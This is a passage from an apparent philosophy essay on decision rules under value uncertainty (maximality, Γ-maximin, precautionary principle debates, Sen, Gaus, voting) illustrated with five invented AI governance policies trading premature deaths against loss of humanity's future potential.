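| Staged | 4.70 | 2.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Pause | 4.00 | 3.20 | 1.40 | 0 |
| Ban | 4.50 | 4.10 | 2.30 | 0.50 |

Γ-maximin picks Pause, which never does worse than 4.0. Γ-maximax picks Fast, which might do as well as 1.8. Minimax regret picks Staged, whose largest regret is 0.9, against 1.0 for Fast and 1.4 for Pause. (The two ends of the range are enough, because a policy's regret is always largest at one of them.)

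Each rule therefore picks a different one of the three policies that maximality permits, so maximality is compatible with caution, boldness and compromise. None of the rules could pick Race or Ban. If b is better than a on every standard, b also has a higher worst case, a higher best case and smaller regret throughout, so a cannot win under any of the three rules.

A well-known drawback of minimax regret is that its choice can depend on options the agent does not take. Suppose Pause becomes unavailable. Ban is then the best policy at w = 0.5, so Fast's largest regret drops to 0.5, while Staged's stays at 0.9. The rule switches from Staged to Fast, which violates condition α. It is odd for a government to become bolder because it has lost a cautious option it was not going to use.

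A more serious problem is that all three rules, like Vinding's midpoint rule, make choices that depend on the unit. They compare a policy's score at one exchange rate with its score at another, so the scores need a common unit. Measured in percentage points of lost potential instead of deaths, Fast's loss runs from 10 to 18 and Pause's from 8 to 32. Γ-maximin then picks Fast, Γ-maximax picks Pause, and minimax regret picks Fast. The worst case is the standard on which lost potential matters most if a death is equally bad on every standard, but the one on which deaths matter most if a percentage point of lost potential is equally bad on every standard. The valuation set does not determine which of these to hold fixed, so a rule that assumes the worst must also specify the unit.

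*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025) states Γ-maximin for an agent with one utility function and many probability functions. This avoids the problem. In the example of the free test, the government used w = 0.3 and did not know whether the risk of Fast was 5 or 11 percentage points. Γ-maximin selected Pause, and would do so in either unit, because changing the unit divides every loss by 0.3. Worst-case rules are therefore easier to defend when the government is unsure of the risks than when it is unsure how to value them.

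### Peterson's case against the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle has no agreed wording. According to the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scholars and activists issued in 1998, goes further and calls for precautions even when science has not fully established cause and effect. Critics, including the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in *Precautions & nature*, argue that the weak versions are trivial and the strong ones incoherent. In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) reports the usual complaint that precautions can do harm too, so a strong principle would forbid them as well. Pause, with three billion premature deaths, would be an extreme example of a harmful precaution.

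In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson tried to prove the charge that the precautionary principle is incoherent. He looked for conditions so weak that every version of the principle would imply them, and showed that they conflict with other requirements on good decisions. The more powerful of his two theorems uses four conditions.

| Condition | Content |
|---|---|
| Precaution | If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, prefer the other, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely. |
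| Archimedean condition | If a nonfatal outcome becomes more likely relative to a better nonfatal one, some decrease in the relative likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it. |
| Total order | The agent can rank all acts, and the ranking is transitive. |
| Dominance | If an act does at least as well as another in every state, the other is not preferred. |

"Fatal" here means only that an outcome is bad enough to cross a threshold. To illustrate the Archimedean condition, suppose a gamble gives equal chances of gaining 10, gaining 5, losing 5 and losing 10. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the gain of 10 to the gain of 5 makes the gamble worse, but then moving ten points from the loss of 10 to the loss of 5 restores its expected value.

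Boyer-Kassem's main objection is to the Archimedean condition. Supporters of the precautionary principle think some outcomes are so bad that no ordinary benefit can make up for them. The condition assumes instead that all outcomes are commensurable, including money in one place and lives in another, and that fatal and nonfatal outcomes can offset each other given the right probabilities. Supporters of the principle will therefore reject the condition, and they can do so without contradicting anything they believe.

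In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2017) maintained that he could answer each objection. In a second article, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) replied that the theorem only identifies where precaution departs from cost–benefit analysis. He also doubted that the theorem could be extended to outcomes that cannot be compared. If he was right, the theorem would not undermine the principle in cases where deaths and lost potential cannot be fully ranked against each other.

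Boyer-Kassem also argues that Peterson's precaution condition misdescribes the principle, because it depends only on the probability of each act's most likely fatal outcome. Suppose a repair team can fix a leaking nuclear plant in two ways. The first method kills the team in one scenario, with a probability of 10%, and the second kills it in five scenarios, with a probability of 4% each. (The percentages are added here for illustration.) Peterson's condition favours the second method because 4% is less than 10%, although that method makes the team twice as likely to die. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, replies that scenarios with the same results should count as one, and that the condition applies only where each act has one fatal outcome. This repair is fair, because showing that a general principle fails in these simple cases is enough to show that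 it fails as a general principle.

### Stewart's two theorems

Stewart proves versions of both theorems without assuming that the agent can rank her options. He assumes only that she has a choice function, which selects at least one acceptable option from every menu. Maximality and E-admissibility both define such a function. His proofs also allow for an agent who cannot say which of two events is more likely.

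His first theorem shows that two conditions are inconsistent:

- Precaution: if one act is more likely than another to end in catastrophe, it is unacceptable in a choice between the two. If they are equally likely to end in catastrophe, both are acceptable.
- Covariance: suppose an act is more likely to produce a worse outcome than a better one. Swap the states in which these two outcomes occur and leave the rest alone. In a choice between the old act and the new one, only the new one is acceptable.

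The proof swaps one catastrophe for another. Take the pandemic that kills four billion people and human extinction, and suppose that extinction is worse.

| | State 1 (97%) | State 2 (1%) | State 3 (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | No catastrophe | Extinction | Pandemic |
| Policy B | No catastrophe | Pandemic | Extinction |

1. Both policies have a 3% chance of catastrophe, so by precaution both are acceptable.
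2. Policy B is more likely to cause extinction than the pandemic. Swapping the two turns B into A, so by covariance only A is acceptable.
3. Policy B is therefore both acceptable and unacceptable.

The theorem refutes any principle that counts catastrophes without regard to how bad they are. A defender can avoid this result by dropping the clause about equal likelihoods, and Stewart allows that some would. But the remaining principle is unattractive, because it still requires a government to accept a 3% chance of extinction to avoid a 3.1% chance of the pandemic.

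Stewart's second theorem uses a weaker form of precaution and a much weaker form of the Archimedean condition:

- Precaution: suppose two acts have one catastrophic outcome each, neither catastrophe is more choiceworthy than the other, and neither is negligibly unlikely. If one act is sufficiently more likely to bring about its catastrophe, it is unacceptable in a choice between the two.
- Trade-offs: there is at least one pair of acts with the same possible outcomes, exactly one of them catastrophic and none negligibly unlikely, where the act that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe is still acceptable.

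The trade-off condition directly contradicts the principle, because it requires an exception to a rule that allows none. The theorem is useful because it shows that a single exception is enough to refute the principle, and two invented policies can provide one.

| Policy | New medicine, no premature deaths | No new medicine, 3 billion premature deaths | Lost potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10% | 88% | 2% |
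| Bold | 80% | 12% | 8% |

The expected loss is 2.64 + 2w for Careful and 0.36 + 8w for Bold, so Bold is better if w is below 0.38. If w can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, maximality and E-admissibility permit both policies. Precaution forbids Bold if a probability of 8% is sufficiently greater than one of 2%. In that case, maximality and E-admissibility violate precaution by allowing the trade-off, even though they treat the two policies as incomparable.

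This answers Boyer-Kassem's doubt about extending the theorem but not his main reply, because a committed believer in precaution can refuse every such trade-off. Stefánsson thinks few people would refuse them all. He observes that most people support AI research despite warnings that it could end in catastrophe, because they expect it to bring fewer traffic deaths and more accurate diagnoses.

To cover incomparable options, Peterson had suggested that if an agent may choose one of two incomparable options, she may also choose the other. Stewart points out that this fails for rules that permit whatever is best on some acceptable ranking. E-admissibility, for example, permits Fast but forbids Staged, even though the two are incomparable. Stewart's theorems do not need Peterson's assumption.

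Defenders of the precautionary principle who accept some trade-offs usually add a proviso that lets regulators ignore small risks, and Stefánsson proves that the two obvious versions lead to problems. Suppose a regulator ignores any difference in risk below half a percentage point. It then relaxes its rules twelve times, each time adding 0.4 points of risk for a benefit that seems worth it. Every step looks like an improvement, but the last set of rules is 4.8 points riskier than the first, so a precautionary regulator must rank it below the first, and its preferences violate transitivity. Suppose instead that the regulator ignores any total risk below half a percent. It can approve twelve AI systems one by one, each with an independent 0.4% chance of catastrophe, and end up with a total risk of nearly 5%. To avoid this, it would have to evaluate together every system it will ever consider,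 which is not feasible.

### Trade-offs first, then caution

Stewart suspects that the conflict arises because people apply trade-offs and precaution at the same time. He considers a rule with two stages, which Levi and others studied before him. The agent first discards every option that is not E-admissible, then applies Γ-maximin to what is left. Among the five policies, Fast and Pause survive the first stage. Measured in deaths, Fast has a worst-case loss of 5.0 and Pause one of 4.0, so the rule picks Pause. (Measured in percentage points of lost potential, it would pick Fast.)

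The rule also picks Careful, with a worst-case loss of 3.64, over Bold, with a worst-case loss of 4.36. But it compares worst cases only when the acceptable exchange rates don't settle the choice. If every acceptable exchange rate were below 0.38, only Bold would survive the first stage, and the rule would choose it despite the higher risk.

Γ-maximin alone gives the same answer as the two-stage rule for the five policies, but the two rules can differ. In Troffaes's example with six gambles, Γ-maximin selects gamble 5, which guarantees 2.35. That gamble is not E-admissible, so the two-stage rule selects gamble 3, which has a worst case of 2.28.

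The difference can be much larger than that. Suppose one policy leads to ten million deaths if some hypothesis is true and none if it is false, a second policy does the reverse, and a third leads to 5.1 million deaths either way. Nobody has any evidence about the hypothesis, so every probability is acceptable. Whatever the probability, at least one of the first two policies has five million expected deaths or fewer, so the third is never best. The two-stage rule therefore rules out the third policy and leaves the two that might each lead to ten million deaths, whereas Γ-maximin would select the third.

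Stewart acknowledges the general worry that a vast gain in security may be worth a small sacrifice elsewhere, but knows of no precise and coherent rule that captures it. A coin flip between the first two policies would result in five million expected deaths whatever the truth is, so it would help here if the government may use one. Otherwise, the example is a good reason to apply Γ-maximin to every option that maximality permits.

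### Catastrophe first, then trade-offs

The philosophers Paul Bartha, Tyler DesRoches and Daniel Steel reverse the order. Their lexical rule, as Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, sets it out, gives every outcome two scores. The first is −1 if the outcome is a catastrophe and 0 if it is not. The second is an ordinary utility. An agent should choose B over A if

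- B has a lower probability of catastrophe, or
- the probabilities of catastrophe are equal and B has a higher expected utility on the second score.

The rule satisfies every standard axiom of expected utility theory except continuity, the axiom that implies a good enough chance of a gain can justify some risk of any loss. It avoids Peterson's contradiction because it rejects all trade-offs between catastrophes and ordinary goods.

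The rule's choice among the five policies depends on what the government counts as a catastrophe. If the catastrophe is lost potential, the rule selects Ban, which has the lowest risk, at 1 percentage point. Steel and Bartha (2023), in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle*, extend the rule to several catastrophes. When these are equally bad, the agent minimizes their expected number. If every premature death counts as an equally bad catastrophe, the rule therefore selects Race, which has the fewest expected deaths, at 0.95 billion.

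Maximality rules out Ban and Race, because Pause is better than Ban and Fast is better than Race at every acceptable exchange rate. The lexical rule still selects them because it treats the exchange rate as infinite in one case and zero in the other. Both values fall outside the range of 0.1 to 0.5 that the government accepts.

Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023), in *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?*, allow an agent to recognise several kinds of catastrophe and arrange them in a hierarchy. One of their cases is the exclusion of men who have sex with men from donating blood, which health authorities defended as a precaution against HIV and opponents condemned as discrimination. An agent may rank one of these harms above the other, or place them on the same level and trade them off. Applying the hierarchy to AI policy restates the problem, because ranking lost potential highest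 leads to Ban, ranking deaths highest leads to Race, and placing them on the same level requires an exchange rate between them.

Stefánsson objects that a sharp threshold between catastrophes and other outcomes makes tiny differences decisive. Suppose a pandemic counts as a catastrophe if at least x patients need intensive care. A government is about to decide against a lockdown because its experts expect at most x − 1 such patients and the economic gain is large. Then one more expert, the least trustworthy of them, predicts x. If there is any chance that this expert is right, the lexical rule implies that no economic gain could justify avoiding the lockdown.

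Making the threshold vague leads to other problems. Suppose each policy in a series adds one more patient and a large economic gain to the one before. If one patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe, each policy is better than the one before. But the last is clearly catastrophic and the first clearly is not, so the first is better than the last. The ranking is therefore circular, and every policy is worse than some other. If the government may never choose an option that is worse than another, it has no permissible choice.

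This objection may not apply to extinction, since Stefánsson grants that extinction could differ in kind from near-extinction. It is harder to avoid for lost potential, which means losing "most" of the good future, because "most" is a matter of degree. Bartha and DesRoches defend the rule mainly as a faithful model of how people reason about precaution in actual cases. Like Steel, they also defend it on practical grounds, because it is simple to use when nobody can state the utilities and probabilities precisely. The rule may work well when precautions require little sacrifice and only one catastrophe is possible, but it is a poor approximation when the precaution itself causes the loss of billions of lives.

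### When the worst case should decide

Some philosophers defend plain maximin, which compares the worst possible outcomes and ignores probabilities altogether. Γ-maximin gives the same result if every probability function is acceptable, and amounts to maximizing expected utility if only one is. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits maximin to special conditions, which he takes from Rawls. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sets them out as follows:

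- The agent has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The agent cares little for what it could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the agent can hardly accept.

In Gardiner's example, one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and another leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the probabilities, the second option is sensible because the extra $50 matters little. Gardiner adds that this reasoning applies only if the threats are realistic.

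Pause does not meet Gardiner's conditions, because two billion more people die under it than under Fast, and no government could care little about that. A precaution that delays a new AI system by a week comes much closer to meeting them than one that delays it for decades.

Sunstein considers four objections to this use of maximin. The easiest to grant is that Gardiner's version risks being trivial, because people should obviously remove a possible catastrophe if doing so means giving up almost nothing. But real precautions require large sacrifices. Eliminating the worst cases for AI would, he says, also eliminate extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. A defender of maximin must therefore either restrict it to precautions that require little sacrifice or explain why it still applies when the sacrifice is large.

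Economists have also objected that maximin requires infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein thinks the objection is mistaken if the probabilities are truly unknown, because it relies on examples in which the disaster is known to be very unlikely. But he accepts a version of it when the probability is known to lie within a range, such as 0.02% to 0.05%. Γ-maximin handles this case better. If the disaster would kill a million people, the expected toll at the highest probability is 500 deaths, so Γ-maximin rejects a precaution that would itself kill more than 500 people. Plain maximin would accept any precaution that would kill fewer than a million.

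Other economists, such as Milton Friedman, deny that unknown probabilities exist, arguing that people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but this does not mean the dogs know the odds. He has more sympathy for the objection that complete uncertainty is rare, since regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities. But he thinks exceptions occur and that people are living with some of them.

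Sunstein advises asking how much worse the worst case is and what the government gives up by avoiding it. It may be possible to answer both questions without knowing any probabilities. If a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million, banning it to avoid the loss makes little sense. He also imagines a society that spends so much on removing hazards of unknown probability that it cannot afford to deal with very bad hazards that have a 90% chance of occurring.

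His questions do not favour caution in the choice between Fast and Pause. Pause reduces the highest loss by 1.0 billion deaths but increases the lowest by 1.4 billion. A government would need a reason to give the reduction more weight than the increase.

### Caution as an attitude to risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak offers such a reason without relying on unknown probabilities. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that rational people can differ in how much weight they give to worse outcomes, even if they agree on every probability and utility. For a gamble with two outcomes, where the better one has probability p, its risk-weighted expected utility is

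u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)].

This is ordinary expected utility when r(p) = p, and the agent is cautious when r(p) = p². Suppose success as a musician has a utility of 10 and a probability of 0.1, success as a lawyer has a utility of 1 and a probability of 0.99, and failure is worth 0. Music has the higher expected utility, 1 against 0.99, but with r(p) = p² law has the higher value, 0.98 against 0.1. Unlike under maximin and the lexical rule, a large enough benefit can still outweigh a risk of disaster.

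Buchak argues that someone who chooses for others without knowing their attitudes to risk should assume those people are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. Climate policy affects future people whose attitudes nobody knows, so governments should accept high costs to reduce even a fairly small chance of disaster. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), she argues that this caution about risk is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than pessimism about unknown probabilities.

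To apply the theory to the five policies, suppose that each death toll is certain and that each risk is a chance of losing the whole future, which is as bad as 100w billion deaths. The risk-weighted loss, in billions of deaths, is then d + 100w × [1 − r(p)], where d is the death toll and p is the probability that the future survives. With r(p) = p², the loss is 1 + 15.36w for Fast and 3 + 3.96w for Pause. Pause is therefore better if w is above about 0.18, compared with 0.33 without risk weighting. This makes the government more cautious, but maximality still permits Fast, Staged and Pause, because their order depends on w.

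Stronger risk aversion changes the permissible set. With r(p) = p⁴, Pause beats Fast, Staged and Race at every rate from 0.1 to 0.5. But Ban now beats Pause if w is above about 0.26, so the government has to choose between Pause and Ban. Someone who thinks p⁴ is unreasonably cautious will not accept either result as binding.

Buchak's theory has an advantage over worst-case rules here because it does not require a common unit for comparing different exchange rates, and it can be combined with maximality one rate at a time. But the attitude to risk is a premise separate from maximality, and so is the decision to apply Γ-maximin in a second stage or to give one catastrophe priority. Maximality by itself can require Pause only if every acceptable rate is above one third, and in that case the caution comes from the valuation set. Deeper uncertainty does not make maximality more cautious, since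 adding standards can make more policies permissible but never fewer. A government that wants to be more cautious the less it knows must therefore add a principle of precaution to maximality and defend it separately.

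## Public decisions without a single quantity to maximize

A government that adds a principle of precaution to maximality has to defend it to citizens who weigh deaths and lost potential differently. The valuation set can represent these citizens if each accepts just one exchange rate. Suppose five citizens accept the rates 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The table shows how bad each citizen thinks each of the five invented AI policies is, in billions of deaths.

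| Policy | w = 0.1 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.3 | w = 0.4 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 1.85 | 2.75 | 3.65 | 4.55 | 5.45 |
| Fast | 1.80 | 2.60 | 3.40 | 4.20 | 5.00 |
| Staged | 2.70 | 3.20 | 3.70 | 4.20 | 4.70 |
| Pause | 3.20 | 3.40 | 3.60 | 3.80 | 4.00 |
| Ban | 4.10 | 4.20 | 4.30 | 4.40 | 4.50 |

All five prefer Fast to Race and Pause to Ban. They disagree about each of the other eight pairs.

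### Agreeing on what to reject

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen argues that people can compare two real alternatives without first describing a perfectly just society, which is where many theories of justice begin. In the same way, they can compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is the tallest mountain. He wants people to test their rankings through public reasoning, an open discussion that includes arguments from people in other countries. The comparisons shared by all the rankings that survive this discussion form a partial ranking. A society can then reject any option that ranks below another and choose from the rest without claiming to have found the best.

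One of Sen's examples is health care in the United States. If people agree that several universal coverage schemes would each be more just than leaving some people uncovered, they can reject the existing system before they agree on which scheme to adopt. Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft both wanted to abolish slavery, although Sen imagines that Smith would have left more room for markets afterwards. The five citizens can reject Race and Ban in the same way, which leaves Fast, Staged and Pause, the policies that maximality permits.

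A government that will not act until it has found the best policy may never act. In an old story, Buridan's ass starves between two haystacks because it cannot work out which is better. Sen prefers to think that the ass could not rank the stacks and was holding out for the best, rather than that it was indifferent, as people often say, because an indifferent ass would lose nothing by eating either one. Either stack was better than starving, so the ass should have eaten one of them. If developers face no restrictions until the government decides, a government that keeps searching for the best policy ends up with Race, which all five citizens think is worse than Fast.

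Sen distinguishes tentative incompleteness, which more information or thought might remove, from assertive incompleteness, which is a settled conclusion that two options cannot be ranked. Buridan's ass probably faced the tentative kind, since one haystack was very likely bigger, but it had to eat before it could find out which.

Sen counts the rankings that survive impartial criticism, so he does not require everyone's preferences to agree. A rule of unanimity would have protected slavery, because slave-owners wanted to keep their slaves. Suppose a sixth citizen has an exchange rate of 0.04 and so prefers Race to Fast. The group would then no longer agree to reject Race. If this citizen owns an AI company and can defend the rate only by pointing to its profits, public reasoning gives the others grounds to disregard it. If the citizen sincerely doubts that the future will be good, the others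 have no such grounds. Sen provides no test for when a ranking has survived criticism, and his most persuasive examples, such as slavery and famine, are cases in which nearly every impartial ranking agrees.

### Rules that everyone has reason to accept

In *Précis*, a summary of his book on social morality, the philosopher Gerald Gaus argues that one person may demand that another obey a rule only if the other person has sufficient reason to accept it, judged by her own values. Otherwise, he argues, morality is authoritarian, because some people simply obey others.

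To test a rule, Gaus imagines idealized versions of real people, who reason well but keep their own values. Each one ranks the proposed rules and the option of having no shared rule on the matter. The eligible set contains the rules that everyone ranks above that option. Gaus then removes any rule that everyone considers worse than some other rule in the set. He designed this test for moral rules and thinks ordinary public policy needs a different kind of justification, so applying the test to AI policies extends his idea.

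The result depends on what would happen without a shared rule.

| Baseline | Policies that all five citizens prefer to it |
|---|---|
| Race | Fast |
| Fast | None |
| Staged | None |
| Pause | None |
| Ban | Pause |

If the baseline is Race, only Fast is eligible, because the citizen with a rate of 0.1 prefers Race to the other three policies. If the baseline is Ban, only Pause is eligible, and the citizen with a rate of 0.5 is the only one who objects to Fast or Staged. The same citizens, with the same values, therefore get a bolder policy when the baseline is Race than when it is Ban.

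Gaus's principles support either baseline. Lister (2011), reviewing Gaus's *The Order of Public Reason*, explains that Gaus starts from "blameless liberty", which means that anyone who wants a rule has to justify it, while the absence of a rule needs no justification. This suggests that developers should be free to do as they like unless everyone has reason to restrict them, which makes Race the baseline. But Gaus also thinks it is wrong to use one's liberty to interfere with other people's agency without justification, and a developer who puts everyone's future at risk arguably does that. If so, developers should have to justify each system to the people it endangers, which makes Ban the baseline.

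The theory of individual choice has a similar rule. Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory*, drops completeness and adds an inertia assumption, under which an agent leaves her status quo only for an alternative she prefers. An agent with a valuation set therefore leaves the status quo only for something better on every valuation. If she accepts all rates from 0.1 to 0.5, she gives up Race only for Fast and Ban only for Pause, and she never gives up Fast, Staged or Pause for another of the five policies. These results match those in the table.

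The two approaches can lead to different results once a law is in force. Suppose the government has already adopted Pause. Bewley's agent would keep it, but Gaus's citizens would still compare it with having no rule. If having no rule means Race, the citizens with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 would object to Pause.

A regulator that follows Inertia never leaves Pause for Fast, so it cannot end up with a soured Pause. But the rule rewards whoever acts first. If a company releases its systems before the government has a policy, Race becomes the status quo, and the regulator can then switch only to Fast.

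### When several rules are eligible

The eligible set may contain more than one rule. Suppose that without a shared rule there would be five billion premature deaths and a 10-point risk of lost potential. All five citizens would prefer any of the five policies to having no rule, so every policy would be eligible. Race and Ban would then drop out because everyone prefers Fast to Race and Pause to Ban. That again leaves Fast, Staged and Pause.

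Gaus thinks people can settle on one of these rules without justifying a procedure for choosing among them, because each person gains by following the rule that others follow. For example, suppose the exchange rates belong to five countries instead of five citizens, and each country suffers an extra 0.5 billion deaths for every other country with a different policy. If all five adopt Fast, the country with a rate of 0.5 thinks Pause would be better by 1 billion deaths, but switching alone would add 2 billion. If all five adopt Pause, the country with a rate of 0.1 thinks Fast would be better by 1.4 billion, but switching alone would again add 2 billion. Either policy is therefore stable once every country has adopted it. Gaus holds that a rule people converge on in this way becomes the uniquely justified one, even if they converged by chance.

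He does not rely on voting or bargaining because there are many ways to organize them, and people disagree about which is best. Lister is not sure that this rules out democratic choice, and his doubt seems right. If an accident can produce a justified rule even though nobody has justified the accident, a vote should be able to do so too, and people can at least discuss the options before they vote.

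### The case against a single scale

Governments often avoid these problems by measuring everything in one unit. Cost–benefit analysis adds up each policy's benefits in money, subtracts its costs, and recommends the one with the largest net benefit. To include deaths, analysts use the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from how people trade money against small risks of death. For example, if workers accept a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death for an extra $1,000 a year, the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Eckersley (2019) notes in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that the US Environmental Protection Agency uses this measure, while Britain's National Health Service counts quality-adjusted years of life.

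The legal philosopher John Finnis argues that basic goods such as life, knowledge and friendship have no common measure, so it makes no sense to tell a government to maximize their total. This may be a good argument against adding such goods together, but people can still rank options that share no unit. Sen thinks people who insist on a single scale are comfortable with counting but uncomfortable with using judgement.

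The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson criticizes using the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs to put a dollar value on life. A worker with children to feed and few other offers may take a dangerous job for very little extra pay. Her choice does not show how much she values her life, and is even weaker evidence of which safety laws she would support as a citizen. The problem is worse for lost potential, because people who will never be born cannot pay for the chance to exist.

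The philosopher Henry Richardson argues that intelligent deliberation includes revising one's aims after learning what is possible, whereas a cost–benefit standard takes the weights as given. Suppose that citizens discussing Pause, one of the five policies, discover that most of the deaths it causes come from delays to medical systems that add little risk. They draft a version that exempts those systems and leads to 1.2 billion premature deaths and a 3-point risk. Its loss is 1.2 + 3w, lower than that of any original policy at every exchange rate w from 0.1 to 0.5. Everyone can now agree on a policy without changing their exchange rate. An analyst could have calculated that the new policy was better, but only after someone had thought of it.

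Eckersley's objection comes from population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. Any scale that includes lost potential has to make such comparisons, and each of the following principles seems plausible:

1. Some population P, in which everyone is equally and extremely well off, is at least as good as any population whose lives are all barely worth living.
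2. Making everyone in P better off and adding people with lives barely worth living gives a result at least as good as P.
3. If enough people are added, it is at least as good again to have an equal population of the same size in which everyone is slightly better off than the people added.
4. Making everyone in that equal population a little better off is a further improvement.

The last three principles imply that the final population is better than P. But the lives in the final population are still barely worth living, so the first principle implies that P is at least as good. Therefore, no complete ranking can satisfy all four principles.

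Eckersley proves that at least two of the comparisons in this circle must be left open, because if all but one hold, transitivity ranks the remaining pair. Some philosophers would rather give up the first principle and keep a complete scale. Eckersley does not try to refute them, but thinks it irresponsible to build one controversial answer into a system that makes decisions about people's lives.

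The legal scholars Matthew Adler and Eric Posner defend cost–benefit analysis as a practical procedure that roughly tracks overall well-being and helps politicians supervise officials. This defence doesn't require the procedure to measure everything that matters. It is reasonable for comparing two road-safety schemes, but much less reassuring for Fast and Pause, because their ranking depends entirely on w, and the procedure has no overall measure of well-being to track unless someone has already chosen a rate.

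### Does every choice imply a price?

Another common defence is that governments cannot avoid putting a price on lives. If a government refuses to spend $20 million on a barrier that would save one life, it has shown that it values that life at less than $20 million, even if it doesn't admit this. Defenders conclude that governments should state the price openly so that people can criticize it.

The five policies can be used to test this argument. If a government chooses the policy with the lowest loss at a single exchange rate, its choice implies the following about that rate.

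| Choice | Rates at which it is the best policy |
|---|---|
| Race | Below 0.05 |
| Fast | 0.05 to 1/3 |
| Staged | None |
| Pause | 1/3 to 1 |
| Ban | Above 1 |

A government that chooses Fast reveals only that its rate, w, is between 0.05 and one third, and the top of that range is more than six times the bottom. A government that chooses Staged reveals no rate, because it might have picked Staged to limit its largest regret or as a compromise between two parties. A government that tosses a coin between Fast and Pause also reveals no rate. An observer can calculate what rate would have justified a choice, but this does not show that the government used that rate or that the rate is right.

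Comparing several choices can reveal inconsistent priorities. Suppose one ministry rejects a safety rule that would reduce the risk by one percentage point but lead to 0.3 billion premature deaths. Another ministry adopts a different rule that reduces the risk by the same amount but leads to 0.4 billion. The rejection makes sense only if a one-point reduction is worth at most 0.3 billion premature deaths, and the adoption only if it is worth at least 0.4 billion. If the government had adopted the rejected rule instead of the other one, it would have reduced the risk by the same amount with 100 million fewer premature deaths.

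This is the best argument for attaching prices to decisions, but it does not require anyone to know the correct price. Like the agent who refuses both of Elga's bets, the ministries go wrong because no single rate supports all their choices together. A government can check for this inconsistency by looking for one rate that fits all its decisions. If a range of rates fits, the government does not need to pick one.

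Stating the implied range also helps citizens. They may not be able to say what w is, but they may have a view on whether a one-point risk to the whole future is worse than a third of a billion deaths. Anyone who thinks the risk is worse has a reason to prefer Pause to Fast. The government can publish that figure to inform people about its decision without basing the decision on it.

### Voting and lotteries

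Once the government has rejected Race and Ban, it still has to choose among the remaining policies. According to Eckersley, an AI system that cannot rank its options could, for example, do nothing, ask a human, choose at random or search for a clearly better option, but none of these is ideal. A government has more ways to proceed, but as Sen observes, people's preferences can depend on how a choice is made, including who makes it. Someone might accept Pause from an elected parliament but resent it if a committee of AI executives imposed it.

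In a majority vote, Fast beats Pause by three votes to two. It also beats every other policy, so the order of the votes makes no difference. The citizens disagree only about w, and as w rises, any two policies change places at most once, so the majority always agrees with the citizen in the middle, whose rate is 0.3. If that citizen's rate rose to 0.34, Pause would win.

Voting becomes less stable if people also disagree about the facts. Suppose three voters have rates of 0.1, 0.35 and 0.4, and the third believes that Staged would cause only 1.6 billion deaths.

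| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.1 | Fast | Staged | Pause |
| w = 0.35 | Pause | Fast | Staged |
| w = 0.4, optimistic about Staged | Staged | Pause | Fast |

Fast beats Staged, Staged beats Pause, and Pause beats Fast, each by two votes to one. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet discovered this paradox. If the chair puts two policies to a vote and then sets the winner against the third, the third always wins, so the chair can choose the result by choosing the order of the votes. Maximality does not have this weakness because it is path independent, meaning that its result does not depend on the order in which the policies are considered.

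Whoever writes the ballot can also influence what the original five citizens choose. If the only options are Race and Staged, Race wins by three votes to two, even though every voter would rather have Fast. A legislature can prevent this by letting any member add an option, and by refusing to hold the vote if everyone prefers a policy missing from the ballot to one that is on it.

Voters do not have to explain their votes, but elected representatives have to face voters at the next election. Neither group answers to people in other countries or to future generations, although the policy affects those people as much as it affects the voters.

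A lottery would give the minority some influence, for instance by matching the vote with a 60% chance of Fast and a 40% chance of Pause. A lottery can also pass Gaus's test even if one of the two policies would fail it alone. Which lotteries pass depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is Ban, all five citizens would accept a lottery between Fast and Pause as long as the chance of Fast was below one half. If the baseline is Race, they would all accept one only if the chance of Pause was below about 3.6%.

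Even when a draw is fair, officials can influence the result by choosing which options to list. If Fast and Pause are the only options and every listed option has the same chance, adding a nearly identical second version of Fast raises the chance of getting some version of Fast from one half to two thirds. A lottery also leaves nobody to defend the result. Wang thinks it is fine to choose arbitrarily between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but that this often seems wrong when the choice is grave, as it was for a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. A government that drew lots between Fast and Pause could still explain why both were on the list and why it had stopped looking for further reasons. If it could not explain why it had stopped looking, citizens could fairly complain that it had avoided its job.

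### Deliberation and scoring

Wang holds that people can often resolve a hard choice by deliberating, and come to prefer one option without learning new facts. Sen likewise expects public discussion to change the weights people use. He gives the example of India, where debate about inequality between men and women led people to recognize the importance of freedoms they had overlooked, such as the freedom to depart from traditional family roles. All five citizens would choose the same policy if discussion moved their rates to the same side of one third. But it might not, and if the incompleteness is assertive, the citizens may understand one another perfectly and still disagree.

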